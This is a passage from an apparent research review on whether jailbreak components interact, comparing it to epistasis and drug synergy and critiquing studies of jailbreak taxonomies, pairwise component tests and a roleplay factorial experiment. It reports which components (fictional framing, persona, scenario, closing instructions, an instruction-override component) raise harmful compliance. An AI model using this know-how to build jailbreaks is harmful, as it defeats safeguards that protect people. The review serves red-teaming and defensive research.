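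Log-odds aren't automatically the right scale either, because success rates are averages over requests that differ. Suppose the model always refuses half of the requests, and the other half behave like the middle row of the table. The overall success rates are then 6% with neither component, 25% with either and 44% with both. Adding one component raises the overall log-odds by 1.66, but then adding the other raises them by only 0.86. The components therefore look redundant in log-odds, though they don't interact on any individual request. In percentage points, their effects happen to add exactly.

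#### The same problem in genetics

Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) simulated five mutations whose effects added perfectly, then passed the totals through a curve that flattens at high values. A standard analysis of the results found interactions among as many as four mutations, all of which came from the curve rather than from any biological interaction between the mutations.

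Sailer and Harms separate the two explanations by plotting each observed value against the value that addition predicts. The points follow a smooth curve if only the scale is wrong, but scatter around the curve if particular mutations interact. They applied this to seven published data sets and found a curved scale in five. After they corrected for it, interactions of three or more mutations remained in all seven and accounted for between 2.2% and 31.0% of the variation. In one data set, about a fifth of the interactions changed sign after the correction.

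The curve has to be kept simple, because a flexible enough curve will pass through every point and leave no interactions to find. Biologists still disagree about how much epistasis is real. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) argues that most studies overestimated it, either because they left out the curve or because they measured everything against a single reference sequence, so noise in that one measurement appeared as many interactions. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* replies that either a global curve or a set of specific interactions can fit the same data, so the disagreement is over which description is more meaningful.

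An experiment with only two components can't show whether their effects add. If each component raises the success rate both alone and alongside the other, the four results always add on some scale. With more components, the same scale has to work for many combinations at once, so the effects can fail to add.

*From genotypes to organisms* (2020) points out that changing to a scale that preserves the order of the results can create or remove differences in the size of an effect, but can't turn a benefit into a harm. The paper is about mutations, but the point holds equally for the smoking trial, where each set of messages went from helpful to harmful when the other was present. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) found a reversal in harmless prompts. Asking for the answer in Norwegian instead of English made it about 224 words shorter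 when the prompt was in English, but about 76 words longer when the prompt was in Norwegian, an interaction of +301 words.

### Three tests of synergy

Pharmacologists have long argued about when two drugs are synergistic, and three of their tests apply to jailbreaks. Let p and q be the success rates of two components on their own, and assume for now that the plain request never succeeds. The composite may have to beat

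- the better single component, max(p, q);
- independent chances, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), a standard known as Bliss independence;
- the sum, p + q.

Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, compare these tests for two drugs with effects of 30% and 20%. To count as synergy, the combined effect must exceed 30% when compared with the better drug, 44% under independent chances, and 50% under the sum. An effect of 65% passes all three tests, 47% would pass the first two, and 40% would pass only the first.

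The three thresholds correspond to different amounts of overlap. Imagine 100 requests, of which one component succeeds on 30 and the other on 20. If the 20 are all among the 30, an attacker who tries each component separately succeeds on 30 requests. If the two sets are unrelated, six requests will typically be in both, and the attacker succeeds on 44. If the sets don't overlap, the attacker succeeds on 50. So a composite that succeeds on 40% beats either component, but may still be worse than trying them separately. A researcher who keeps the results for each request can count the actual overlap.

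The sum is a poor test at high success rates. Two components that each succeed 60% of the time add up to 120%, which no composite can beat. Independent chances never exceed 100%, but the formula needs a correction when the plain request sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds at a rate c, and each component independently rescues some of the refused requests, the expected rate is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − c).

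This correction can change whether a composite counts as synergistic. In the bottom row of the log-odds table, the composite succeeds 98.2% of the time. That is below the 98.6% predicted by the uncorrected formula but above the 97.2% predicted by the corrected one, so the composite counts as synergistic only after the correction.

Both the sum and independent chances can also make a drug look synergistic with itself. In an example from Foucquier and Guedj, four units of a drug have an effect of 25%, and eight units have an effect of 91%. Someone who mistook two four-unit doses for different drugs would expect a combined effect of 50% from the sum or 44% from independent chances, and would wrongly conclude that the drugs were synergistic. Two jailbreak components that are the same technique in different words could look synergistic for the same reason. Pharmacologists can avoid this error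 with Loewe additivity, a standard based on how much of one drug would replace a given dose of the other. It requires measuring the effect at many doses, so it can't be applied to a component that is only present or absent.

No single test suits every purpose. At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, researchers agreed that anyone claiming synergy should name the model of combined effects behind the claim, as Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015) recount in *What is synergy?* Jailbreak researchers could usefully do the same. An attacker mostly cares whether a composite beats the best alternative use of the same number of tries. A defender who wants to predict untested composites needs to know whether the effects add on some scale.

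### Factorial studies of ordinary prompts

Factorial experiments on harmless prompts show how often parts of a prompt interact outside jailbreaks. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, ran an early one on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and on Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions. The models judged how two sentences are logically related. The researchers varied ten factors, including the wording of the instruction, the number of worked examples and whether the examples came from a different task. They tested each of the 1,536 resulting setups on the same 600 items.

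The accuracy of the large models ranged from below chance to 67%, depending on the setup. The quality of the instruction had the largest main effect and also interacted with many other factors. Calibration, a method for correcting a model's bias towards certain answers, had eight significant interactions. On average it lowered accuracy for all but the smallest models, which got their best results when the researchers combined calibration with particular instructions and with examples from another task. The number of examples and the balance of answers among them had few or no interactions, so their small average effects were a reasonable guide to most setups. Only some parts of a prompt were therefore close to modular. However, the researchers counted statistically significant interactions in raw accuracy and didn't test whether some of them would disappear on another scale.

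Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran a larger experiment on a much smaller task. They gave two open models the sum 3+2 in 8,192 different prompts. Each prompt combined one of seven short instruction texts, or none, with any subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. The score was based on the probability that the model assigned to the answer 5. Adding up a separate effect for each part of the prompt explained 72% of the variation in scores for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers read the probabilities directly instead of sampling answers, so random variation in the answers can't explain the rest. Most of it must come from interactions between the parts or from the scale used for the scores.

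Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, studied something closer to a composite jailbreak, since their three factors were output format, persona and urgency. Each factor had three levels. The model could answer freely or had to wrap its code in JSON or XML, two common data formats. The prompt assigned it no persona, a generic developer persona or an expert one, and conveyed no urgency, moderate urgency or an emergency. The researchers tested all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five older OpenAI models, for 22,140 runs.

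The researchers predicted the effect of each combination of three constraints by adding their separate effects, then compared the prediction with the actual result. They call the gap a three-way interaction, but it also includes any two-way interactions. GPT-4o-mini fell short of the prediction in all eight combinations, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. GPT-4o fell short by 4.2 points on average, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 slightly exceeded the prediction, by 1.7 and 1.3 points. The researchers left o3-mini out of this comparison. It solved 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt, and each constraint alone raised that by 20 to 30 points, so adding three effects would predict a score of at least 119.8%.

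The largest shortfall came from GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. Adding the separate effects predicted a score of 85.4%, but the model scored 73.2%. The paper describes this as a degradation of 12.2 points, but the score was only 0.6 points below the 73.8% for the plain prompt, which had no constraints. The combination lost the improvements that JSON and urgency had each brought on their own. The choice of scale doesn't explain the gap, since adding the effects in log-odds also predicts about 85%.

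The evidence for GPT-4o-mini is still weaker than eight shortfalls out of eight would suggest, because all eight additive predictions use the same plain-prompt score. Each prediction subtracts that score twice, so if the score was 2 points too low by chance, all eight shortfalls are 4 points too large. Park and colleagues describe this problem with using a single reference in genetics. The significance tests don't settle the question, because they compare pairs of conditions, such as the best single constraint and the worst combination of three, rather than comparing each combination with its additive prediction.

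The interactions also differed between closely related models. On GPT-4o-mini, combinations with JSON fell short by 10.7 points on average and those with XML by 4.6. On GPT-4o, XML had the larger shortfall, about 7 points compared with about 1 for JSON.

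## Dividing jailbreaks into components and pairing them

A factorial experiment on jailbreaks needs a list of components, which researchers usually make by reading prompts and naming the techniques they notice. Two groups can divide the same prompt differently, and any finding about whether components help or hinder each other depends partly on how the researchers divided the prompts.

### Lists of components disagree

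*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) merges earlier taxonomies of jailbreak techniques into one with seven top-level families: persuasion, roleplay and fiction, claims of special privileges, overloading the model's attention, disguised text, conflicting goals, and misleading context. For persuasion, it reduces a published list of forty techniques in thirteen groups to six categories. Treating persuasion as a single component leaves combinations within it untested, but keeping all forty techniques gives 780 pairs to test before adding any from other families.

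The same name can also refer to different components. In one recent list, "cognitive hacking" means using logical fallacies to argue with the model. Giarrusso and colleagues cite an older taxonomy in which the same name covers roleplay and fictional scenarios. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks that take several turns of conversation, cautions that methods under one of its labels share an objective but can work quite differently.

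The choice of level also affects what an automated search can find. In *H4RM3L*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) report that their search produced significantly weaker jailbreaks when it had only two generic text operations than when it also had human-defined components.

Some taxonomies exclude combinations from the start. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, requires every jailbreak prompt to have exactly one label. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that overlapping labels would inflate the benchmark's apparent coverage and make results hard to compare between releases. Their taxonomy therefore leaves out prompts that combine several techniques without a clearly dominant one. The benchmark followed in October. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark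 v1.0* (2026), Maple, Yucel and colleagues assign each jailbreak to one of seventeen mechanisms by its "dominant mechanism". This rule is sensible for scoring, but it attributes a composite's entire effect to one component, so nobody can use the category scores to study how components interact.

People chose the boundaries in all of these lists to suit a purpose. Researchers might do better to define a component by what it changes inside the model. That would require knowing more about how jailbreaks work, and Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, still describe the mechanisms as poorly understood. Lists with chosen boundaries can still be useful, but people should be able to apply them to real attacks, and the components should behave consistently when combined.

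### Labels on real attack dialogues

Giarrusso and colleagues applied their list to human-written attacks. They asked 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome to spend two hours each attacking Minerva-7B-instruct, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students worked on nine tasks. Some had ordinary jailbreak goals, such as getting information that could cause physical harm. In others, the students tried to make the model hallucinate or reveal a secret word from its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the developer. The students produced 1,364 dialogues with about three attack prompts each, and 185 of the dialogues (13.6%) succeeded. The researchers then labeled each dialogue by hand with every technique they found in it.

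Most of the dialogues received more than one label. The paper doesn't give the exact share, but its counts for the seven families give a rough average. Students used no technique in 110 dialogues, and in another 51 they relied mainly on trigger text that a program had generated in earlier research. The researchers counted those 51 dialogues separately. The remaining 1,203 dialogues have 2,296 family labels, or about 1.9 each. Roleplay and fiction was the most common family, appearing in 51% of all dialogues.

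The first claim about modularity, that components recur, therefore holds for this group of students, but it's the easiest of the five claims to satisfy. Some students used well-known templates that combine several techniques, so roleplay may be common partly because those templates include it.

#### Success alone and in combination

Dialogues without any technique succeeded 6.4% of the time, while the rates for the seven families of techniques ranged from 9.4% for disguised text to 17.2% for misleading context. Successful and failed dialogues both contained an average of 1.9 families, so Giarrusso and colleagues' totals give little support to their suggestion that attackers combine techniques because the techniques complement each other.

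The most effective pair of techniques succeeded in 6 of 20 dialogues (30%). One of the two techniques succeeded in 31.1% of all the combined attacks that include it, which works out to 19 of 61. It therefore succeeded in 13 of 41 (32%) in the other combinations, so its partner in the best pair made no visible difference. The best pair also didn't beat gradual escalation over several turns, which succeeded in 12 of 36 dialogues (33%) when used alone.

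These numbers are small, so 6 successes in 20 could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 12% to 54%. The students also chose their own techniques, and they may have combined more of them on harder tasks or after simpler attempts had failed. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty. When the task was to break an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, 48% of attacks succeeded, and the researchers acknowledge that this skewed the overall results. A technique that students used on that task will look effective even if it contributes nothing. The dataset is therefore weak evidence of what the combinations do, although it is good evidence of which techniques people use together.

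#### Giving the list to a detector

If the taxonomy describes something real about attacks, it should help a detector find them. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 dialogues, all successful attacks, and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. They left out the tasks about system prompts and secret words. GPT-5 recognized 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks it had otherwise missed, but missed 2 it had otherwise caught. A split as uneven as 13 to 2 would be unlikely if the taxonomy had no effect.

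However, the test included no harmless dialogues, so a detector that calls everything an attack would have scored 100%. Many of the techniques in the taxonomy also occur in innocent conversations, since people write fiction, ask for roleplay and explain that something is urgent. A list of these techniques may simply make the detector more likely to call any conversation an attack, and there is no way to tell without testing it on harmless dialogues.

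In a second test, GPT-5 read each dialogue up to the model's final answer and had to name the techniques. The researchers measured recall, the share of the human labels that GPT-5 also found. When GPT-5 hadn't seen the taxonomy, they matched its descriptions to the closest categories.

| Level of the taxonomy | Recall without the taxonomy | Recall with the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Seven families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
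| Second level | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Third level | 0.17 | 0.23 |

GPT-5 found only about a quarter of the families that people had marked, even when it was given the definitions. Part of the gap may come from the task, because GPT-5 was asked to name the techniques likely to make the attack succeed, while the human labels covered everything in the dialogue. The paper also doesn't report how often two human annotators agreed, so it's unclear what a good score would be. But GPT-5 recognized 78% of the attacks as attacks in the first test. Apparently a detector can recognize an attack without dividing the prompt into the parts a person would choose, but a defense that depends on identifying individual components has to do that harder task.

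### Every ordered pair of twelve components

Students choose their own combinations, so to study interactions, researchers need to assign them. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested every ordered pair of twelve components, including translation, ciphers, scrambled characters, paraphrasing, fictional framing, roleplay and false claims. Each component is a set of instructions for a language model to rewrite a harmful request in a particular style. To make a composite, the researchers had the model rewrite the request with the first component, then rewrite the result with the second. Because the order matters, twelve components give 12 × 11 = 132 pairs.

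They applied each pair to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, and tested the results on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model, for a total of 68,640 composite prompts per model. An attack counted as a success only if one automated judge rated the answer unsafe and another rated it as satisfying the original request. The first judge agreed with human labels on 94.35% of a separate set of about 10,800 model outputs. Neither judge seems to mistake plain refusals for successes very often, since two of the components scored 0.0% on both OpenAI models.

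#### One strong component and eleven weak ones

The researchers first ran each component alone on all 520 requests. The averages for the other eleven components in this table can be calculated from their individual scores.

| Target model | Average of all twelve | Fictional framing | Average of the other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11.9% | 63.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.8% | 69.9% | 9.8% |
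| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.0% | 46.6% | 3.4% |

Fictional framing, with a 46.6% success rate, is far stronger than anything else on the list. Roleplay, which Giarrusso and colleagues place in the same family, succeeded on only 1.7% of requests on GPT-4 Turbo. Testing whole families instead of individual components would have hidden this difference. The gap may partly reflect how well the researchers wrote the instructions for each component, because a single set of instructions represents each technique.

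#### The persistence test

The second rewriting can remove the component that the first one added. If the model first puts a request into a cipher and then paraphrases the result, the cipher may be gone. Bugnot and colleagues therefore checked whether both components were still recognizable in the final prompt. They used a separate classifier for each component, again a language model, and called a composite complete only if each classifier detected its component.

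When character scrambling came first, most pairs produced no prompts containing both components. Pairs with false claims kept both components most often, in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average. Components that change the meaning or the argument generally persisted more often than those that change the letters.

The paper's finding that roughly half of all pairs fail to preserve both components is a product of its method. To avoid judging pairs on a handful of prompts, the researchers discarded every pair below the target model's median number of complete prompts (those that kept both components), and a cut at the median always removes about half. The median itself is more informative. It was 134 for DeepSeek, so half of the pairs kept both components in about a quarter of their prompts or fewer.

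The classifiers were right 91.67% of the time on 266 hand-labeled composites, all made from a single harmful request. If their mistakes are independent, both classifications of a prompt are right only about 84% of the time. Some "complete" prompts therefore contain just one component.

These results count against the second of the five claims, that components survive being combined, but they test survival under only one procedure. The rewriting model receives no instruction to preserve the earlier component and no information about which features matter. A person who wanted both components could write them together, or add the second around the first without changing it. Survival therefore depends on how the search makes new candidates as well as on the components, much as a schema's survival in the schema theorem depends partly on the chance that crossover doesn't cut through it.

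#### The validity test

For the remaining pairs, Bugnot and colleagues asked whether the composite beats its better component. Let S(A) and S(B) be the success rates of two components on all 520 requests, and let S(A, B | complete) be the success rate of the pair on the prompts where both persisted. The pair passes if

S(A, B | complete) > max(S(A), S(B)).

Depending on the target model, between 5% and 14% of the 132 ordered pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests. The discarded pairs count as failures here. Among the pairs that the researchers compared, about 10% to 28% passed.

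Most pairs did worse than their better component alone, even when the prompt contained both. One of the clearest cases involves an explicit instruction to ignore earlier instructions, which hardly ever worked alone. Bugnot and colleagues combined it with each of four methods of disguising or rewording the request. On average, both components remained in 338 of 520 prompts, but only 0.76% of the prompts containing both succeeded. Alone, the four methods had succeeded on about 5% of requests, averaged over the three models. The added instruction seems to have removed most of their small effect, possibly because such a blatant instruction itself triggers refusals.

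#### Why most of the gains come from fictional framing

A pair can look like an improvement when compared with its weaker component. Suppose one component succeeds on 3% of requests, fictional framing succeeds on 47%, and the two together succeed on 40%. The pair does 37 points better than the first component but 7 points worse than fictional framing alone.

Bugnot and colleagues found that several pairs with fictional framing second did much better than their first component alone, but consistently worse than fictional framing alone. Putting fictional framing first generally lowered the success rate further. They describe fictional framing as a contextual amplifier of weaker components. A simpler explanation seems to be that fictional framing accounts for most of a pair's success and the other component makes it less effective. Order probably matters because of the rewriting procedure, since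 the second component's rewrite produces the final text.

### How much the pairing study can support

The study gives strong evidence that chaining two simple rewrites, without search or feedback, usually doesn't beat using the better one alone. It's less clear which of the successful pairs are really better than either rewrite alone, and whether the failures come from the components themselves.

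#### Chance

Bugnot and colleagues report no repeat runs, error bars or significance tests, although both the rewriting model and the target models can give different outputs each time. For a pair with 134 complete prompts and a success rate near 10%, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points. The single-component rate, based on 520 requests, has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A gain of 5 points would then be well within the range of chance. Each single-component rate is also the baseline for up to 22 pairs, so one rate measured too low by chance can make many pairs look better than they are.

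If every pair were exactly as good as its better component, random variation would put about half of the pairs above that component. About 66 pairs remained after the cut at the median, so about 33 would pass, or 25% of the original 132. The actual share was only 5 to 14%, so many pairs must be truly worse than their better component, and the number that passed gives no reason to think that any are truly better. Some individual gains were large and may be real, but the researchers would have to run those pairs again to confirm them.

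#### A selected subset against a full baseline

The validity test compares success rates on different sets of requests. The pair's rate covers only the requests where both components persisted, while the rates for single components cover all 520. The rewriting model may well handle mild requests more faithfully than extreme ones, in which case the pair's rate would be based on easier requests.

Suppose component A does nothing, and component B succeeds on 20% of the 260 milder requests and none of the 260 harsher ones, for an overall rate of 10%. If both components persist only in the milder half, the pair scores 20% and passes the test easily. The bias could equally hide real gains. Computing each single component's rate on the same requests as the pair's would fix this, and it needs no new experiments because the researchers ran every component on every request.

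#### Damage from the rewriting

The persistence classifiers check whether a component is still recognizable, not whether it is still as effective. A second rewriting might keep the story clearly fictional but drop the details that made the framing effective. The pair would then score lower than fictional framing alone, and this would look like interference between the two techniques even though the lost details caused the drop.

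As a control modeled on the headless chicken test, the researchers could replace one component with a neutral rewriting step, such as a request to reword the text lightly, and measure how much the success rate falls. If it falls as much as with a real second component, the loss comes from rewriting itself. Pairs that include paraphrasing come close to this control, but the paper doesn't analyze them this way.

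#### Beating the best component is not the same as adding

The validity test uses the weakest of the three standards for synergy in the previous section, so a pair can pass even when its combined effect is much smaller than the sum of its components' separate effects.

A researcher can learn more from a failing pair. If a component raises the success rate when used alone but lowers it when added to fictional framing, its effect has changed direction. No choice of scale can make such effects add, just as none could for the text messages in the smoking trial. The study seems to contain many such reversals, so it gives better evidence against additivity than for synergy. The evidence isn't conclusive because the paper doesn't report how often the plain requests succeeded. Without that fourth condition, a researcher can't calculate an interaction or confirm that a component with a 2% success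 rate helps at all.

#### Different models, different pairs

No pair consistently improved on its components across all three target models. One table in the paper marks a pair as a gain on all three, but that may mean a gain over only one of the two components. Bugnot and colleagues conclude that successful combinations depend on the model and don't transfer reliably between models.

The result rules out perfect agreement between the models. If the same pairs worked everywhere, the 7 or so that passed on the most resistant model would have passed on the others too. But random error would also produce disagreement. If passing on one model had nothing to do with passing on another, the expected number of pairs that pass on all three would be only about 0.1, so finding none is unsurprising. The study lacks a second run on the same model as a control. If a pair that passes on GPT-4 Turbo often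 fails when the researchers repeat the experiment on that model, we can learn little about DeepSeek from its failure there.

The prompts may also have differed between target models. Persistence depends only on a prompt's text, yet the number of complete prompts differs between models, which suggests that the researchers generated new composites for each one. If so, some of the apparent differences between models come from the prompts.

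#### Older models

Bugnot and colleagues chose models that block most direct requests but still comply with some weak jailbreaks, because interactions can't be measured on a model that refuses everything. The three models are now several generations old, and more or fewer pairs could pass on newer ones. On a well-defended model, two components with constant effects in log-odds can look strongly synergistic in percentage points, so more pairs would pass. But newer models may have learned to recognize common techniques, so that adding one makes refusal more likely.

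Results from the MLCommons benchmark hint at the second possibility. Maple and colleagues compared the answers of eight open-weight models to 264 harmful requests with their answers to the same requests inside eleven known jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but they lowered it on three of the five larger models. The researchers list several possible reasons, including that the automated judges made errors, that the models failed to understand the altered requests, or that the models detected the jailbreak itself and refused regardless of the request inside it. If the last explanation is right, an attacker who adds a familiar component to a working prompt could make it less effective on such a model.

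## Three components of roleplay prompts, tested in every combination

The pairing study gave no success rates for plain requests, and its rewriting often erased a component. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) avoided both problems in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* with a full factorial experiment. They wrote four roleplay templates, divided each into the same three components, and tested all eight combinations on the same requests.

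The persona gives the model a role. The scenario places the request inside an imagined situation. The closing instructions follow the request and set the task, the rules and the form of the answer. The researchers assembled every prompt from fixed blocks of text, so adding one component left the others intact. The components are broad, and the closing instructions in particular combine several techniques. The experiment can't detect interactions between techniques within a component.

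The researchers took 257 harmful requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another standard set. For each one, they wrote a benign request with the same topic, grammar and kind of output. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.1 labeled each answer as a refusal, harmful compliance or neither. The researchers generated only one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next word, so retries couldn't inflate the rates.

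### The scenario and the closing instructions

Without a persona, the scenario raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points when the instructions were present. The instructions raised it by 53.7 points when the scenario was present. The interaction, calculated in the usual way, was +35.0 points, which is enough to work out what each component did by itself:

scenario alone = 38.4 − 35.0 = 3.4 points

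instructions alone = 53.7 − 35.0 = 18.7 points

The two components' separate effects add up to 22.1 points, but together they raised compliance by 57.1 points (3.4 + 53.7). The models complied with 13.6% of the plain requests on average, and the other rates in this table are calculated from this baseline.

| Components present | Harmful compliance | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.6% | −1.85 |
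| Scenario | 17.0% | −1.59 |
| Closing instructions | 32.3% | −0.74 |
| Both | 70.7% | +0.88 |

The scenario and instructions together succeed on 70.7% of requests, nearly twice the rate predicted by adding their separate effects, whether in log-odds (38%) or percentage points (36%). In log-odds, the scenario alone adds 0.26 and the instructions alone add 1.11, but together they add 2.73 rather than 1.37. The composite also passes all three tests of synergy, because its success rate is well above that of the better component (32.3%), the rate expected if the two worked independently, corrected for the plain-request rate (35%), and the sum of the two components' rates (49%).

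However, these averages combine very different requests. The models complied with at most 4.5% of the plain AdvBench requests, but with 14.5% to 35.4% of the plain HarmBench requests. Suppose the models would answer 13% of all requests regardless of the prompt, and about 0.7% of the rest without any components. If the two effects add exactly in log-odds on those remaining requests, the overall rates almost exactly match the table. The averages therefore can't prove that the components interact on any individual request. Even so, a defender who added up the components' average effects, on either scale, would have badly underestimated the composite.

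### Adding the persona

The interaction between the scenario and the instructions was +35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 points with it. The difference, −44.2 points, is the three-way interaction. Despite this negative interaction, adding the persona to the other two components still raised compliance by 12.4 points.

Rates from the three models other than Qwen3 suggest a different explanation.

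| Components present | Harmful compliance, three models |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.6% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

One component alone has little effect, adding a second has much more, and adding the third has less than adding the second did. This is close to the hypothetical jailbreak in which each part needed another part to work. Once the prompt includes the persona, the scenario has the other part it needs and can be effective without the instructions.

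Part of the negative interaction also arises because success rates can't exceed 100%. Across all four models, adding the effects with the persona present predicts a compliance rate of 92.3%, but the actual rate was 83.1%. If the persona alone leaves compliance near 18%, as it did in the three models, adding the effects in log-odds predicts only 87 or 88%. Since the scale alone can turn a positive interaction negative, the change of sign is weak evidence that these components conflict.

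The persona's measured effect depends on which other components are already in the prompt. In the three models, it raised compliance by 3.7 percentage points when added to the plain request, 31.2 when added to the scenario, and 14.4 when added to the scenario and instructions together. Removing the persona from the full prompt would reveal only the last of these effects. The full prompt achieved 80.2% compliance, but adding up the separate effects of the three components would predict 35.5% if they were added in percentage points, or 41% in log-odds.

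### Refusal and harmful compliance

At least one component affects more than whether a model refuses. The three models refused at nearly the same rate when requests came with the persona and scenario (23.6%) as when they came with the scenario and closing instructions (23.7%), but harmful compliance was 15 percentage points higher with the second pair. About a quarter of the answers to the first pair were neither refusals nor harmful, compared with about a tenth for the second.

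The closing instructions therefore seem to affect both whether a model refuses and what it writes if it doesn't. Without them, a model may go along with the scenario but produce nothing dangerous because the prompt asks for so little. Some of the measured interaction may exist only because a prompt needs a clear task before compliance can count as harmful.

### How much the labels could change

Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the sampling error by repeatedly resampling the requests. They kept all versions of a request together, so each sample had the same requests in every condition. The resulting intervals are narrow, but they don't account for errors in GPT-5.1's labels. Of the 58,496 labeled answers to harmful requests, 9,302 had labels marked as uncertain, and 8,001 of those answers were counted as harmful compliance.

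The researchers therefore calculated worst cases. They first counted each answer labeled "neither" as harmful or not harmful, whichever would move the estimate furthest. They then did the same for answers with uncertain labels.

| Effect on harmful compliance, in points | Estimate | 95% sampling interval | "Neither" labels can change | Uncertain labels can change too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, with instructions | +38.4 | 36.8 to 40.1 | 30.3 to 47.7 | 9.9 to 57.2 |
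| Instructions, with scenario | +53.7 | 51.9 to 55.4 | 38.3 to 63.0 | 17.9 to 66.1 |
| Persona, with both | +12.4 | 10.8 to 14.0 | 3.1 to 26.0 | −26.5 to 46.3 |
| Interaction, without persona | +35.0 | 32.9 to 37.0 | 11.4 to 51.8 | −10.2 to 64.4 |
| Interaction, with persona | −9.2 | −11.4 to −6.9 | −41.8 to 12.4 | −76.3 to 53.5 |

The first two effects stay positive even in the worst case. The positive interaction could disappear only if the judge overcounted harmful answers to the plain requests and the composites, and undercounted them when only one component was present. Opposite errors on that scale are unlikely. The negative interaction is much less certain, since reclassifying the "neither" answers is enough to reverse it.

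The judge may have labeled some harmless answers as harmful. When the benign requests came with the scenario and closing instructions, it labeled between 32% and 43% of the answers as harmful compliance, depending on the model. The researchers can't tell whether the judge mistook the style of these answers for harm or the template pushed the models into writing something unsafe that nobody requested.

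If the judge is at fault, the success rates of the composites are probably too high, because only an answer that isn't a refusal can be wrongly flagged in this way. Refusals in the three models would still have fallen sharply, from 78.0% for plain requests to 23.7% with the scenario and instructions.

### Parts of a working prompt and arbitrary pairs

These results look very different from those of the pairing study, in which most pairs did worse than their better component alone. Damage from rewriting explains some of the difference, and how the researchers chose their components probably matters too.

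Bugnot and colleagues combined techniques without regard to whether they suited each other, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues started with complete prompts, modeled on patterns from earlier jailbreaks, and separated them into components. The full prompts were very effective, producing harmful compliance rates of 67.9% to 97.3% depending on the model and benchmark. If researchers choose a prompt because it works, and its parts are weak alone, the parts must have a large joint effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such prompts exist, but it gives little indication of how common they are among all possible combinations.

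Within a template, the persona also suits the scenario, and the instructions refer to a task that makes sense in that scenario. The researchers didn't mix components between templates in this experiment, as crossover would require, so a defender can't assume that a scenario from one template would work equally well with closing instructions from another.

### Where the distinction between harmful and benign weakens

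Chowdhury and colleagues also examined what the components change inside the models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a state. The researchers compared states at two places: the request itself and the short stretch between the end of the user's message and the first word of the answer.

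The measurement has four steps.

1. Average the states for plain harmful requests and subtract the average for the matched benign requests. The result, r, is a direction that separates the two kinds of request.
2. Do the same with the requests inside the full roleplay prompt. Call this result δ.
3. Calculate how much of the original difference remains, as (δ · r) / (r · r). A value of 1 means that it is all there, and 0 means that none of it remains in the original direction.
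4. Repeat the calculation at the other place and compare the two values.

In successful jailbreaks, most of the difference between the model's states for harmful and benign requests remained at the request (0.75 to 0.88 of it, averaged over the last quarter of the layers). Just before the answer, only 0.07 to 0.25 of it remained.

The value in step 3 can fall because the difference shrinks or because its direction changes. Both happened in Llama on AdvBench. Just before the answer, the difference had 29% of its original length and a cosine of 0.47 with its original direction, and the product of the two is about 0.14. At the request, the figures were 99% and 0.81.

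The researchers then compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, where the model refused both the plain request and the roleplay version. The values at the request were almost the same in both groups, but just before the answer they were 0.15 to 0.21 higher in the failed jailbreaks. Qwen3 had no failed jailbreaks because it refused no roleplay prompts. Some of the other models' failed groups contained only a few requests, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded small groups.

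The strong signal at the request is partly to be expected. These models process text from left to right, so the closing instructions, which come after the request, can only affect later states. The persona and parts of the scenario come before the request and could have weakened the signal there, but mostly didn't.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* likewise reports that some jailbreaks weaken a model's refusal signal without suppressing its internal representation of harm. Qin, Lian and colleagues found in *Knowing-but-Doing* that some models noted the risk in their written reasoning and then complied.

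### Editing the states

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the weaker signal before the answer contributes to compliance or only accompanies it. They left the prompt unchanged and edited the states directly. Adding the missing part of the difference back into the states just before the answer brought refusals to between 71% and 100% in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, at the best layer and strength for each template. Removing the same kind of signal from plain harmful requests turned between 55% and 97% of refusals into other answers.

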